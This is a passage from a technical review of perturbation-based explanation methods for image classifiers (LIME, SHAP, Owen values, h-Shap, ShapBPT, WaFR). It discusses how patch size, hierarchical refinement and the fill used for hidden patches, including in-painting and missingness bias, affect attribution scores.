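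The tests were not the same for all units, however. Each MorphoSHAP step inserted or removed a whole shape, which may cover half the picture, whereas each SLIC patch covers about 2%. Restoring a large shape first can raise the insertion curve immediately, even if most of its pixels are irrelevant. Pixels that belong to no shape also stay visible while MorphoSHAP computes its scores. If they stayed visible in the tests too, the insertion curve started from a partly visible picture instead of a blank one. A fairer test would restore the same number of pixels at each step.

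Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a classifier relies on fine texture. A zebra's stripes can become separate shapes, but a cat's fur may split into many tiny ones that have no useful names.

### Does the classifier use the same objects?

Segment Anything outlines objects based on what it learned from its own training pictures, not on what the classifier under study has learned. It may outline a dog as a single object when the classifier responds mainly to the texture of the fur, or to the snout together with the lead. An explanation built on Segment Anything's patches could then mislead the reader about what the classifier uses.

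Knab and colleagues reply that the second network affects only the patches' outlines. LIME computes every score from the classifier's outputs, as it does with SLIC patches. When they scrambled the classifier's weights or altered its predictions, the explanations usually changed, so the scores do depend on the classifier. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the scores could be correct for every patch even if the patches group the evidence badly.

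In the deletion check, DSEG-LIME passed on 28 more pictures than the best older segmentation when it explained EfficientNetB4, 16 more for ResNet-101, 8 more for a vision transformer and only 3 more for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Segment Anything draws its outlines without using the classifier, so the advantage of object-shaped patches must depend on the classifier or on how its input is prepared. Knab and colleagues cite the smaller input pictures of some models as one reason for weaker results. The classifiers might also differ in how well they recognise a partly hidden object.

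The objection applies to the older methods as well, since there is no more reason to expect a classifier to work in SLIC patches or grid squares than in whole objects. But object-shaped patches mislead more easily. A high score on an irregular superpixel shows only that something in that area matters, whereas a high score on a neatly outlined dog suggests that the classifier has recognised a dog, even if it needed only a small area of fur.

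Dividing a high-scoring patch further partly checks whether the result depends on the patch outlines. In the zebra example, the second round showed that the striped parts carried most of the evidence, which a single score for the whole animal could not. But if Segment Anything also supplies the parts, the explanation still misses evidence that crosses their boundaries. Repeating the explanation with SLIC patches or a shifted grid inside the object would show whether the same area still scores highest. If it does, the result is less likely to depend on Segment Anything's outlines.

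A patch's score describes how the classifier responds when the patch is hidden, and this meaning does not depend on the classifier's concepts. If hiding the pixels of a dog lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.1, the drop is a fact about the classifier and the chosen fill, whoever drew the outline. The drop does not show that the classifier treats those pixels as one object, and none of the automatic tests of DSEG-LIME or MorphoSHAP measured whether it does.

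## How large should the patches be?

The segmentations described so far range from about 20 patches per picture to almost 700. Large patches mix pixels that mattered with pixels that didn't, while small patches can split the evidence into pieces that score almost nothing on their own.

### Dilution and splitting

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by the tag on its collar, which covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel patch. Hiding the patch lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, so the patch scores 0.6. The score is correct, but the map colours the whole patch, including the 900 pixels that played no part in the prediction. Dividing each patch's score evenly among its pixels can also change how the patches rank. The tag's patch gets 0.0006 per pixel, while a 200-pixel patch that scores only 0.2 gets 0.001 per pixel and looks more important.

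Smaller patches would isolate the tag, but they fail when the evidence is spread out. Suppose the same 0.6 depends instead on ten patches of striped fur, any one of which is enough. Each patch scores 0 when removed alone, because the other nine remain. In an unweighted linear fit, each scores 0.6/512, or about 0.001, because a patch makes a difference only in the one combination in 512 where the other nine are all hidden. Each patch's Shapley value is 0.06, because it comes first among the ten in a tenth of all orders.

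| How the 0.6 depends on the patches | Removing one patch | Unweighted linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten is enough | 0 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| All ten are necessary | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Each of ten adds 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One large patch covers all the fur | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

We calculated earlier that LIME's sampling error with 1,000 copies was about 0.013. That is more than ten times the linear score of 0.001, so the fur that decided the prediction could rank below patches that did nothing. Shapley values avoid this problem, but they are the same in the first three rows, so they can't show whether the classifier needed all the fur or only a little of it.

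### Text boxes, grids and superpixels on documents

Telnoff and colleagues tested several segmentations on scanned documents in September 2026. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, a set of greyscale scans in 16 categories. They used LIME to explain predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the network often confused. They blacked out hidden patches, fitted the linear surrogate without a penalty, and varied the number of altered copies from 100 to 8,000.

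The patches came from Quickshift, SLIC, a 4 by 4 grid or text-recognition software, which drew a box around each piece of text. Other versions kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid. In the table, agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page.

| Patches | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
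|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and one background patch | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 20 by 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
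| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. More copies improved agreement for every segmentation, but segmentations with many patches needed far more copies before the rankings settled. The plain 4 by 4 grid, which ignores the page layout, gave the most stable explanations.

The other columns are harder to interpret. $R^2$ rose slightly from the 10 by 10 to the 30 by 10 grid, although the runs agreed less. A surrogate with more coefficients can fit the same copies more closely by chance, which may also explain why Quickshift had a higher $R^2$ than SLIC but much lower agreement. Quickshift's low deletion area isn't evidence of a good ranking, because its insertion area was just as low. The network's confidence was apparently low on any partly blackened page, whichever patches were missing.

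Adding a single patch for the background cut the insertion area from 0.76 to 0.18, although the text boxes were the same. If the page around the boxes stayed visible in the version with only text boxes, that version's test was easier.

#### Identification codes

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry a printed identification code that gives away the category. An earlier study cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions. An explanation that reveals this reliance is valuable, because the network would fail on documents without such codes.

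Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as the patches, LIME ranked the code first on 15 pages. With SLIC patches, a patch containing the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and the worst was 71. The comparison treats the text-box ranking as correct, which is plausible because covering the codes substantially reduced accuracy in another study they cite.

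The researchers blame the size of the SLIC patches, which they think absorbed the small codes into the background. But a rank of 71 means that SLIC produced at least 71 patches on that page, compared with 16 in the 4 by 4 grid. The researchers never varied the size of the SLIC patches, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of misplaced boundaries.

Dilution and splitting probably both contributed. On a page of 224 by 224 pixels, 71 patches have an average area of about 700 pixels, or roughly 27 by 27. A code might be 40 pixels wide and 6 high. It would stretch across at least two patches and fill less than a quarter of each, so SLIC would both dilute and split it. If the network could still recognise the category from half a code, hiding either patch alone would have little effect. A text box fits the code closely, whatever the code's size.

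For the measures in the table, the number of patches seems to matter more than their outlines. Text boxes combined with a 10 by 10 grid scored almost the same as SLIC on all four measures, even though the boxes kept every piece of text whole. The 4 by 4 grid, which cuts through text, did better than SLIC on every measure except deletion. A cleaner test would compare text boxes with the same number of SLIC patches, or shift the boxes off the text without changing their size.

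### Owen values: scoring patches within patches

No single patch size suits a page that contains both a large table and a tiny code. Some methods therefore begin with a few large patches and divide only those that seem to matter. Many of these methods score the patches with the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977 for games whose players belong to fixed teams.

Unlike the Shapley value, which covers every order of the patches, the Owen value includes only the orders in which each group of patches appears as an unbroken block:

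$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H \subseteq M \setminus \{j\}}\ \sum_{S \subseteq T_j \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{t_j\binom{t_j-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[f(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - f(Q_H \cup S)\bigr]$$

Here $T_j$ is the group that contains patch $i$, $t_j$ is the number of patches in it, and $M$ is the list of all $m$ groups. $Q_H$ contains every patch in the visible groups other than $T_j$. Each of these other groups is therefore either completely visible or completely hidden, which greatly reduces the number of pictures to test. With 16 patches in four groups of four, the classifier processes 464 pictures instead of the 65,536 needed for exact Shapley values.

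The grouping also affects the scores. Suppose a photograph shows three sheep, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability of "sheep" by 0.6. Each sheep has a Shapley value of 0.2. If two of the sheep stand close together and form one group, the lone sheep gets 0.3 and the other two share 0.3, or 0.15 each, although all three have the same effect on the classifier's output.

SHAP, the software package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, applies the same idea to nested rectangles. It cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then cuts the halves in the same way. When a region $T$ is divided into $T_1$ and $T_2$, the score of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

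$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\ T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\ T_1)$$

where $Q$ is the part of the picture outside $T$ that is visible. If a region is not divided any further, its pixels share $f(Q \cup T) - f(Q)$ equally.

An image model might output 0.9 for a complete photograph, 0.1 for a blank one, 0.7 when only the left half is visible and 0.2 when only the right half is. Revealing the left half raises the output by 0.6 when the right half is hidden and by 0.7 when it is visible, so the left half's score is the average, 0.65. Revealing the right half raises the output by 0.1 or 0.2, so its score is 0.15. To score the top and bottom of the left half separately, the program must test each part with the right half hidden and again with it visible.

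Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of settings in which the program tests them, so the number of classifier calls grows about fourfold. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing every region takes 2, 10, 42 and 170 calls for one, two, three and four levels. Even four levels give only 16 rectangles, and reaching single pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 takes about 16 levels, or almost 3 billion calls. SHAP therefore works within a fixed limit, such as 500 calls, and always divides the region with the largest total score next.

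### h-Shap: discarding regions that score zero

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, avoid most of this cost by ignoring regions that appear irrelevant. Their method, h-Shap, works as follows:

1. The program divides the picture into four quadrants and runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants.
2. It computes the exact Shapley value of each quadrant from these 16 outputs.
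3. It discards every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold, such as zero.
4. It divides each remaining quadrant into four and repeats the steps, with everything outside that quadrant hidden.
5. It stops at a minimum size and gives all the surviving squares the same score.

If $k$ squares survive in a picture of $n$ pixels and the minimum size is one pixel, the method needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ calls. For one relevant pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, it needs at most 160 calls.

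The shortcut is safe only if the picture counts as positive whenever at least one relevant part is visible. This is roughly true of a blood smear, where one infected cell is enough for a diagnosis. It is also true of the ten patches of striped fur. Under this assumption, all relevant parts have equal Shapley values, so every surviving square should get the same score.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on artificial pictures containing crosses, blood smears with malaria parasites, and street scenes with green traffic lights. In all three, it found the marked objects more accurately than the other Shapley-based methods and was 10 to 100 times faster. Only GradCAM was faster than h-Shap, but it was less accurate. These tasks suited h-Shap because one cross, parasite or green light was enough to decide the label.

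Patches can also be too small. In the tests on blood smears, h-Shap still worked when the smallest squares were somewhat smaller than a cell, but it failed at 5 by 5 pixels. The network could not recognise an infection from so small a piece of a cell, so the assumption behind the method no longer held. The smallest useful patch therefore depends on how much of an object the classifier needs in order to recognise it. The user can find this size by trying several minimum sizes.

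Evidence can also fall on the boundary between quadrants. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps, which multiplies the number of calls to the model.

### Trees that follow the picture

Rectangles can take many divisions to isolate a slanting or curved object. Rashid and colleagues keep SHAP's scoring method and fixed budget, but replace the rectangles with a tree of regions built from the picture's colours. The program starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

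$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

All three terms describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term $\text{clr}^2$ is the sum, over the colour channels, of the squared difference between the highest and lowest values.

Suppose one merger would create a square of sky, 20 pixels wide, in which each channel varies by 5. Its distance is $75 \times 400 \times \sqrt{80}$, or about 270,000. Another would join part of a dog's ear to the grass in a square 10 pixels wide, in which each channel varies by 60. Its distance is $10{,}800 \times 100 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about 6.8 million. The program merges the sky first, although that region is four times as large. The ear and the grass stay apart until much later, so a search that starts from the whole picture can separate them after a few divisions.

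The method, ShapBPT, generally did better than SHAP's rectangles in seven experiments with different models and images, and often needed fewer classifier calls. However, with a ResNet-50 on 574 ImageNet photographs, rectangles had a slightly better insertion area, though a worse deletion area. Removing colour from the merging rule lowered the best overlap between the explanation and the object's true outline by 24%, while removing the perimeter lowered it by about 4%.

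One experiment replaced the network with an ideal model whose output was the visible fraction of the object. Rashid and colleagues consider this test unbiased because the correct explanation is known, but it favours regions that follow the outline of a whole object. ShapBPT would have less of an advantage with a network that recognises a dog by the tag on its collar.

ShapBPT builds its tree without using the classifier, but Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, use the classifier's outputs to decide which regions to merge. Their program first finds sharp edges and treats each enclosed area as a region. It then runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image replaced by a mean value, and merges neighbouring regions with similar outputs. This usually produces four or five levels, which the program scores with Owen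 values.

Zhou and colleagues want the levels to be consistent, so that a region containing a dog's face counts as "dog" whenever the face alone does. They argue that O-Shap guarantees this, but their proof assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs, which need not be true of a neural network. For example, a network might classify each half of a round plate as a bowl, but not the whole plate.

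On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, O-Shap's average overlap with the marked objects was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for h-Shap. SHAP did better when the maps were compared with boxes drawn around the objects, scoring 0.61 to O-Shap's 0.47. O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per picture, SHAP 3.7 and h-Shap 0.5. Both accuracy scores measure how well the maps agree with human markings, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

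### Images with billions of pixels

Dilution becomes severe in very large images if the number of patches stays the same. A 7 by 7 grid on a picture 8,192 pixels wide has cells about 1,170 pixels wide, so a spot 16 pixels wide fills less than 0.02% of one cell. Patches 8 pixels wide would be small enough, but the picture would have more than a million of them.

Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, published a method for such images in November. It is called WaFR, short for Wavelet Find-and-Refine, and works in five steps:

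1. The program divides the picture into a 4 by 4 grid.
2. It hides each square in turn behind a coarse mosaic of the picture's own colours and records how much the output changes.
3. It selects every square whose change, up or down, is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level.
4. It divides each selected square into four, tests the new squares in the same way, and continues until they are about 8 pixels wide or the budget of calls runs out.
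5. It makes 127 copies with random areas hidden and fits a sparse linear surrogate to rank the areas that the search left undivided.

The search needs at most $17 + 4k\ell$ classifier calls, where $k$ is the largest number of squares divided at any level and $\ell$ is the number of levels. A picture 8,192 pixels wide has eight levels. If only one square is divided at each level, the search takes 49 calls, and the random copies bring the total to 176.

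Danese and colleagues first used artificial pictures, each with one checkerboard target 16 to 256 pixels wide. At every picture size up to 8,192 pixels, WaFR's highest-scored pixel lay inside the target at least 99.5% of the time. At the largest size, the rate was at most 7% for methods whose patches grew with the picture. WaFR needed only about five more calls each time the picture's width doubled.

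The main test used microscope slides of lymph nodes with 1 to 5.5 billion pixels each. The classifier took tiles 224 pixels wide as input, so the search stopped at single tiles. The researchers measured how often a tile with tumour scored higher than a nearby tile without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR reached 0.949 with a median of 176 calls. h-Shap reached 0.922, which was not significantly lower, and SHAP's rectangles reached 0.736. ShapBPT could not run because its tree would have needed about 1.8 terabytes of memory.

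WaFR's clearest advantage over h-Shap was that it needed less computation. On one slide, WaFR called the network 458 times, while h-Shap called it 27,968 times. Without stored results for unchanged tiles, WaFR took a median of 16 minutes per slide and h-Shap took 19 hours. GradCAM located the tumours better than WaFR, but it needs access to the network's internals.

The highest-scored tile lay in a tumour on 100% of slides with the step-by-step search, but on 60% without it. The overall ranking of tiles hardly changed, so the search matters most to a pathologist who wants to know where to look first.

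The results were less clear on smaller sections of slides, between 512 and 8,192 pixels wide. SHAP's rectangles placed slightly more of the total score around the tumours than WaFR did, and ShapBPT ranked the pixels near the tumours better. Tumours often spread over many squares, so the search had to divide more of them. On the largest sections, the search divided an average of about 27 squares at the finest level and 3 at the coarsest.

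### What refinement misses

These methods decide where to look closely from the scores of large regions, and a large region can score zero even if its contents matter. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat side by side, and the classifier's probability of "dog" is

$$f = 0.5 + 0.3h - 0.3c$$

where $h$ is 1 if the dog's head is visible and $c$ is 1 if the cat's face is visible. If both lie in the same quadrant, hiding that quadrant leaves the output at 0.5. Its Shapley value is zero as well, because the two effects cancel whatever else is visible.

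h-Shap would discard this quadrant. WaFR would not divide it during the search. It looks for changes in either direction, which helps with a region that contains only the cat, but here there is no change to find. SHAP and ShapBPT would leave the region until last, and if the budget ran out first, they would give each of its pixels a score of zero. The scores would still add up to the correct total, so nothing would warn the reader that the region contained the two most influential objects in the picture.

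The assumption behind h-Shap, that no part of a picture can count against the label, rules out this case. Real networks can break this assumption. For example, the integrated gradients map of the eye scans gave positive scores to the edges of lesions and negative scores to their interiors.

A search that hides one region at a time can also miss redundant copies of a target, like the two dogs in the earlier example. In two examples from Danese and colleagues, WaFR found only one of two copies in the first and one of four in the second. With trained networks and two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap and two other methods each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. h-Shap should do better in theory, because it hides everything outside the region it is dividing, including the other copies.

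The way a method forms its regions can make cancellation less likely. ShapBPT will probably separate a brown dog from a white cat early. O-Shap tends to keep regions with very different outputs apart until the last mergers. Neither method helps much when opposing evidence lies within a single region of even colour.

WaFR's random copies give another chance to separate the dog's head from the cat's face. They hide areas on a 16 by 16 grid, so each starting square of the search covers 16 cells. If the head and the face lie in different cells, some copies will hide one without the other. But 127 copies are few for 256 cells, so only strong effects are likely to stand out. Dividing a few regions that scored close to zero would be a more direct check, and would take four calls per region.

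## What does the model see when a patch is removed?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes the score from hiding a single patch $p$ as

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the picture with other values in place of the patch. The second term depends on the fill as well as on the patch. Sokol and Flach show how large the effect can be with a photograph of an Eskimo dog divided into 11 patches, as in their LIMEtree example. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 84% on the intact photograph. When they hid ten of the patches, the probability was 78% if each patch took its own mean colour, 56% if each took a random colour, and 15% if all ten turned black. Hiding the same ten patches therefore cost 6, 28 or 69 percentage points.

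### Why a patch can't be left empty

A program can't delete a patch from an image as it can delete a word from a text, because a convolutional network requires a value at every position and none of the available values means "nothing here". A black pixel is the same input whether it is part of a black cat or was used to fill in a removed patch.

Black is still a popular fill for removed patches. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace this to an intuition from linear models, where an input of zero adds nothing to the total. But deep networks add constants along the way, and a black square beside visible fur creates a sharp edge that the photograph did not contain. Many classifiers also first subtract the average colour of their training pictures, so zero stands for a medium grey and black becomes a strongly negative number.

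Using any fill therefore assumes that the classifier treats it as neutral. Sokol and Flach point out that the classifier might treat blue, for example, as evidence for sky or water.

### What each fill leaves behind

Filling hidden patches with a single solid colour hides the borders between them, but their outline against the visible patches remains and can be enough to reveal the object. Chaves, in *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME*, describes a photograph in which a band-aid filled one patch and still looked like a band-aid whatever colour was used to fill the patch.

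By default, LIME replaces a removed patch with the patch's mean colour, which keeps the coarse colours of the picture. If every patch is replaced this way, the result is a mosaic that resembles a low-resolution copy of the photograph. Smaller patches make the copy sharper, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. If each patch is a single pixel, its mean colour is the pixel's own colour, so removing it changes nothing.

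Chaves found that filling a patch with its own mean colour clearly failed in a photograph of a tarantula. The spider lay in a single patch whose mean colour was nearly black, so the filled patch was still a dark, spider-shaped blot. "Tarantula" stayed among the classifier's five most likely classes, and LIME did not rank the spider's patch among the top three. Filling the patch with the average colour of its neighbours instead made the spider almost vanish, and no kind of spider remained in the top five classes.

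Averaging the neighbours has its own weakness. If half of them are blue and half yellow, the average is a grey that matches neither. Chaves therefore also tried the geometric median, which picks the neighbour's colour with the smallest total distance to the others:

$$C_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j \sum_i \|C_j - C_i\|$$

Here $C_i$ is the mean colour of neighbour $i$. With this fill, LIME found the right patches in 11 of 12 photographs, all but the one of the band-aid. Chaves judged the explanations by eye, and the photographs were chosen because LIME's default fill had failed on them, which can only make other fills look better.

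Blurring a patch removes fine detail but keeps rough shapes. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many pictures showed after blurring them completely. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, used blur, added noise or a change of contrast as fills, since all three occur in ordinary photographs. These fills can also leave an object visible, as when a dog's contrast is halved. They compared LIME's explanations of clean pictures with those of distorted versions. With LIME's default distance, a fill that matched the distortion made the two explanations at least as similar as the mean colour did. The advantage was not consistent with a distance modelled on human vision. Two similar explanations can also both be wrong.

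Another option is to paste in content from a different image, which Sokol and Flach suggest but did not test. If a ball replaces the dog's head, the score measures the difference between a head and a ball. A program can reduce its dependence on any one replacement by averaging over many. Prediction difference analysis, a method described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, averages over what the patch would probably contain, given the rest of the picture:

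$$\phi_p = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{\text{rest}}, X_p) \mid x_{\text{rest}}\bigr]$$

where $X_p$ is the random content of the patch. Suppose the classifier's output is 0.9 with a dog's head and 0.3 with grass in its place. Because the dog's body is visible, the program puts a head back 60% of the time and grass the other 40%. The average output is 0.66, so the head scores 0.24 instead of the 0.6 it would get if grass always replaced it. The score now measures what the head adds to what the body already suggests. The method also needs a model of likely image content, which is hard to build.

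| Fill | What can remain of the patch | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| One solid colour | Its outline against visible patches | The effect of covering the area with that colour |
| The patch's mean colour | Its average colour and often its outline | The effect of the detail inside the patch |
| A random colour for each patch | The borders between patches | The effect of colour and detail, but not of outline |
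| Blur | Rough shapes and colours | The effect of fine detail |
| Content from another image | Sometimes its outline | The difference between the old and new content |
| Generated in-painting | Edges from which the program may redraw the object | The effect of replacing the content with a plausible alternative |

### Eleven ways of colouring a hidden patch

Sokol and Flach tested whether the Eskimo dog was typical, using Inception v3 as the classifier. They took square photographs from ImageNet, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels and divided them with SLIC into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 patches. For each division they hid no patches, then one, then two, up to all of them, with 100 random selections at each step.

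They compared eleven colouring strategies. Six used a fixed colour (black, white, red, green, blue or pink), and one used each patch's mean colour. The other four used random colours, either one for all the hidden patches or a separate one for each, and either kept for the whole experiment or drawn afresh. The measure was the squared error

$$SE = (y - \hat y)^2$$

where $y$ is the original probability of the top class and $\hat y$ is its probability in the altered picture. For the Eskimo dog, this gives about 0.004 with mean colours, 0.08 with a random colour per patch and 0.48 with black. A low value means that the classifier could still recognise the picture.

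Mean colour had a lower error than every other strategy, so it hid the least. The gap widened steadily as the number of patches rose from 5 to 40, as expected from the mosaic effect. The other ten strategies were almost indistinguishable. Giving each patch its own random colour lowered the error slightly, presumably because the borders between patches stayed visible, but the effect was negligible on average, so the dog's 56% was unusual.

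Sokol and Flach conclude that explanations should avoid mean colours as a fill. They suspect that this fill distorted a well-known study of a classifier that relied on snow, because the mean colour of snow is off-white. The experiment is good evidence that mean colours leave information behind, but weaker evidence that black removes it cleanly. A large squared error could mean that the black shapes have hidden the dog or that they have confused the classifier, and the error alone doesn't show which.

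### Painting in a plausible background

In-painting programs are neural networks that fill a gap with content that fits its surroundings. The aim is to remove an object without leaving a coloured shape in its place. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies in which these programs replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A doctor can then check whether a classifier still reports disease when the tissue looks healthy, which isn't possible if the lesion is covered with a black square.

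In Chaves's test, in-painting was the only fill that gave good explanations for all 12 difficult photographs, including the band-aid. It took about six minutes per picture instead of one. On 500 ordinary photographs, LIME with in-painting and LIME with mean colours typically shared about three of their top five patches. Some of that disagreement must come from random sampling rather than the fill.

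An in-painting program may also put the object back. One program that Chaves tried redrew a lion from the parts that were still visible. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) had the same problem with LaMa, a fairly small and fast in-painting network. Quickshift often leaves a thin strip of an object outside its patch, and LaMa rebuilt three rose hips from such strips. When the researchers widened the hidden area by 8 pixels on every side, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

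Widening the hidden area changes the unit being scored. For a square patch 37 pixels wide, 8 extra pixels on each side double the hidden area. Hiding one patch then also hides the edges of its neighbours, even if the surrogate's vector marks those neighbours as present, and the patch can get credit for evidence in its neighbours.

Lindl and colleagues measured how realistic the altered pictures were with the Fréchet inception distance. It compares the activations that real and altered pictures produce inside a network, using their averages and how they vary together. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. With 10,000 real photographs and five altered copies of each, the distance was 30.5 for mean colours, 6.7 for LaMa and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older in-painting program. In-painting is therefore not always more realistic than a plain colour. A program can also score well while failing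 to remove anything, for example by redrawing the rose hips perfectly.

Large gaps are difficult to fill even for newer programs. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to repaint the highest-scored areas as the classifier's second most likely class. The researchers stopped at half the picture because beyond that the program often just added another object. LIME's copies are close to this limit, since they are missing about half of their patches on average.

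### When the altered picture is unfamiliar

A classifier learns from complete photographs and may behave unpredictably on one full of black squares. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They hid squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. The model labelled one flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Across 10,000 photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, even when the researchers hid the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions mostly had nothing to do with the original object.

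Other colours and random noise had similar effects, and so did using SLIC patches instead of squares. Blur caused less bias but left more information. The bias was also smaller with very large squares, perhaps because having fewer squares creates fewer artificial edges.

Chaves reports a related finding from earlier research on in-painting, in which the model classified about 20% of LIME's grey-filled copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-woods mushroom. The patches in that experiment were nearly rectangular, so the copies looked like jigsaws with missing pieces.

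Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show why this matters in medicine. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when black squares covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. An explanation based on such outputs could give those irrelevant parts high scores. The researchers measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the change:

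$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of original pictures that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of altered ones. If a model calls half of the original scans healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is about 0.37. Some of that bias may not be an error, since a scan whose tumour is hidden ought to look healthy. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift continued when they avoided hiding the central squares, where tumours were most likely to be.

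Some biases would do little harm to a ranking. If every hidden patch lowered the output by an extra 0.02 because the picture looked stranger, LIME would add 0.02 to every score, and the order would stay the same. But the crossword example shows that real bias depends on how the hidden patches are arranged, which a sum of separate scores cannot capture.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, from black to white, and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. This is compatible with Sokol and Flach's result that solid colours are interchangeable, because the two experiments measured different things. Several colours can lower a classifier's confidence by the same amount on average and still produce different top patches for a given photograph. A user can check for such differences by repeating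 an explanation with two or three fills.

One remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete pictures. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, and many more squares could be removed before its predictions changed. Its LIME scores were also better than random ones at identifying squares whose removal changed the prediction. But an explanation of the new network may not be true of the original.

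Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

A program chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction for each altered picture matches the original prediction for the complete one. This requires only six numbers for two classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, where the correction may overfit its training examples. In tests on medical pictures, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did.

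The aim of this correction is questionable. Some training copies hide the tumour itself, yet the program is still meant to restore the prediction "tumour". It may therefore cancel part of the change that an explanation should measure. The scores also apply to the network and the correction together, although Sridhar and colleagues found that the correction did not reduce accuracy on complete pictures.

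### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow something closer to real removal, because they turn a picture into separate tokens, typically one for each of 196 squares. In the common version described in *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026), a token is a list of 768 numbers, and one further token gathers the information for the final prediction. Jain and colleagues remove part of a picture as follows:

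1. The model turns all 196 squares into tokens.
2. It adds a code to each token for its position in the picture.
3. The program deletes the tokens for the hidden area.
4. The remaining tokens go through the rest of the network as usual.

The program has to add the position codes before it deletes any squares. Otherwise, the remaining squares would close up to fill the gaps and get the wrong codes, and a dog's paws might end up where its head had been.

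This works because the later layers accept any number of tokens. Each layer updates a token with a weighted average of the others, called attention:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of remaining tokens, $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. Suppose a token's weights are 0.5 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0.2 for the grass. If the program drops the head, the weights become 0.6 for the body and 0.4 for the grass. If it paints the head black, the black square still has a weight in the average.

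An attention mask has the same effect without deleting anything, because it sets the weights of unwanted tokens to zero. The fresco study uses one to make a classifier ignore the empty areas around irregular pieces of painted plaster.

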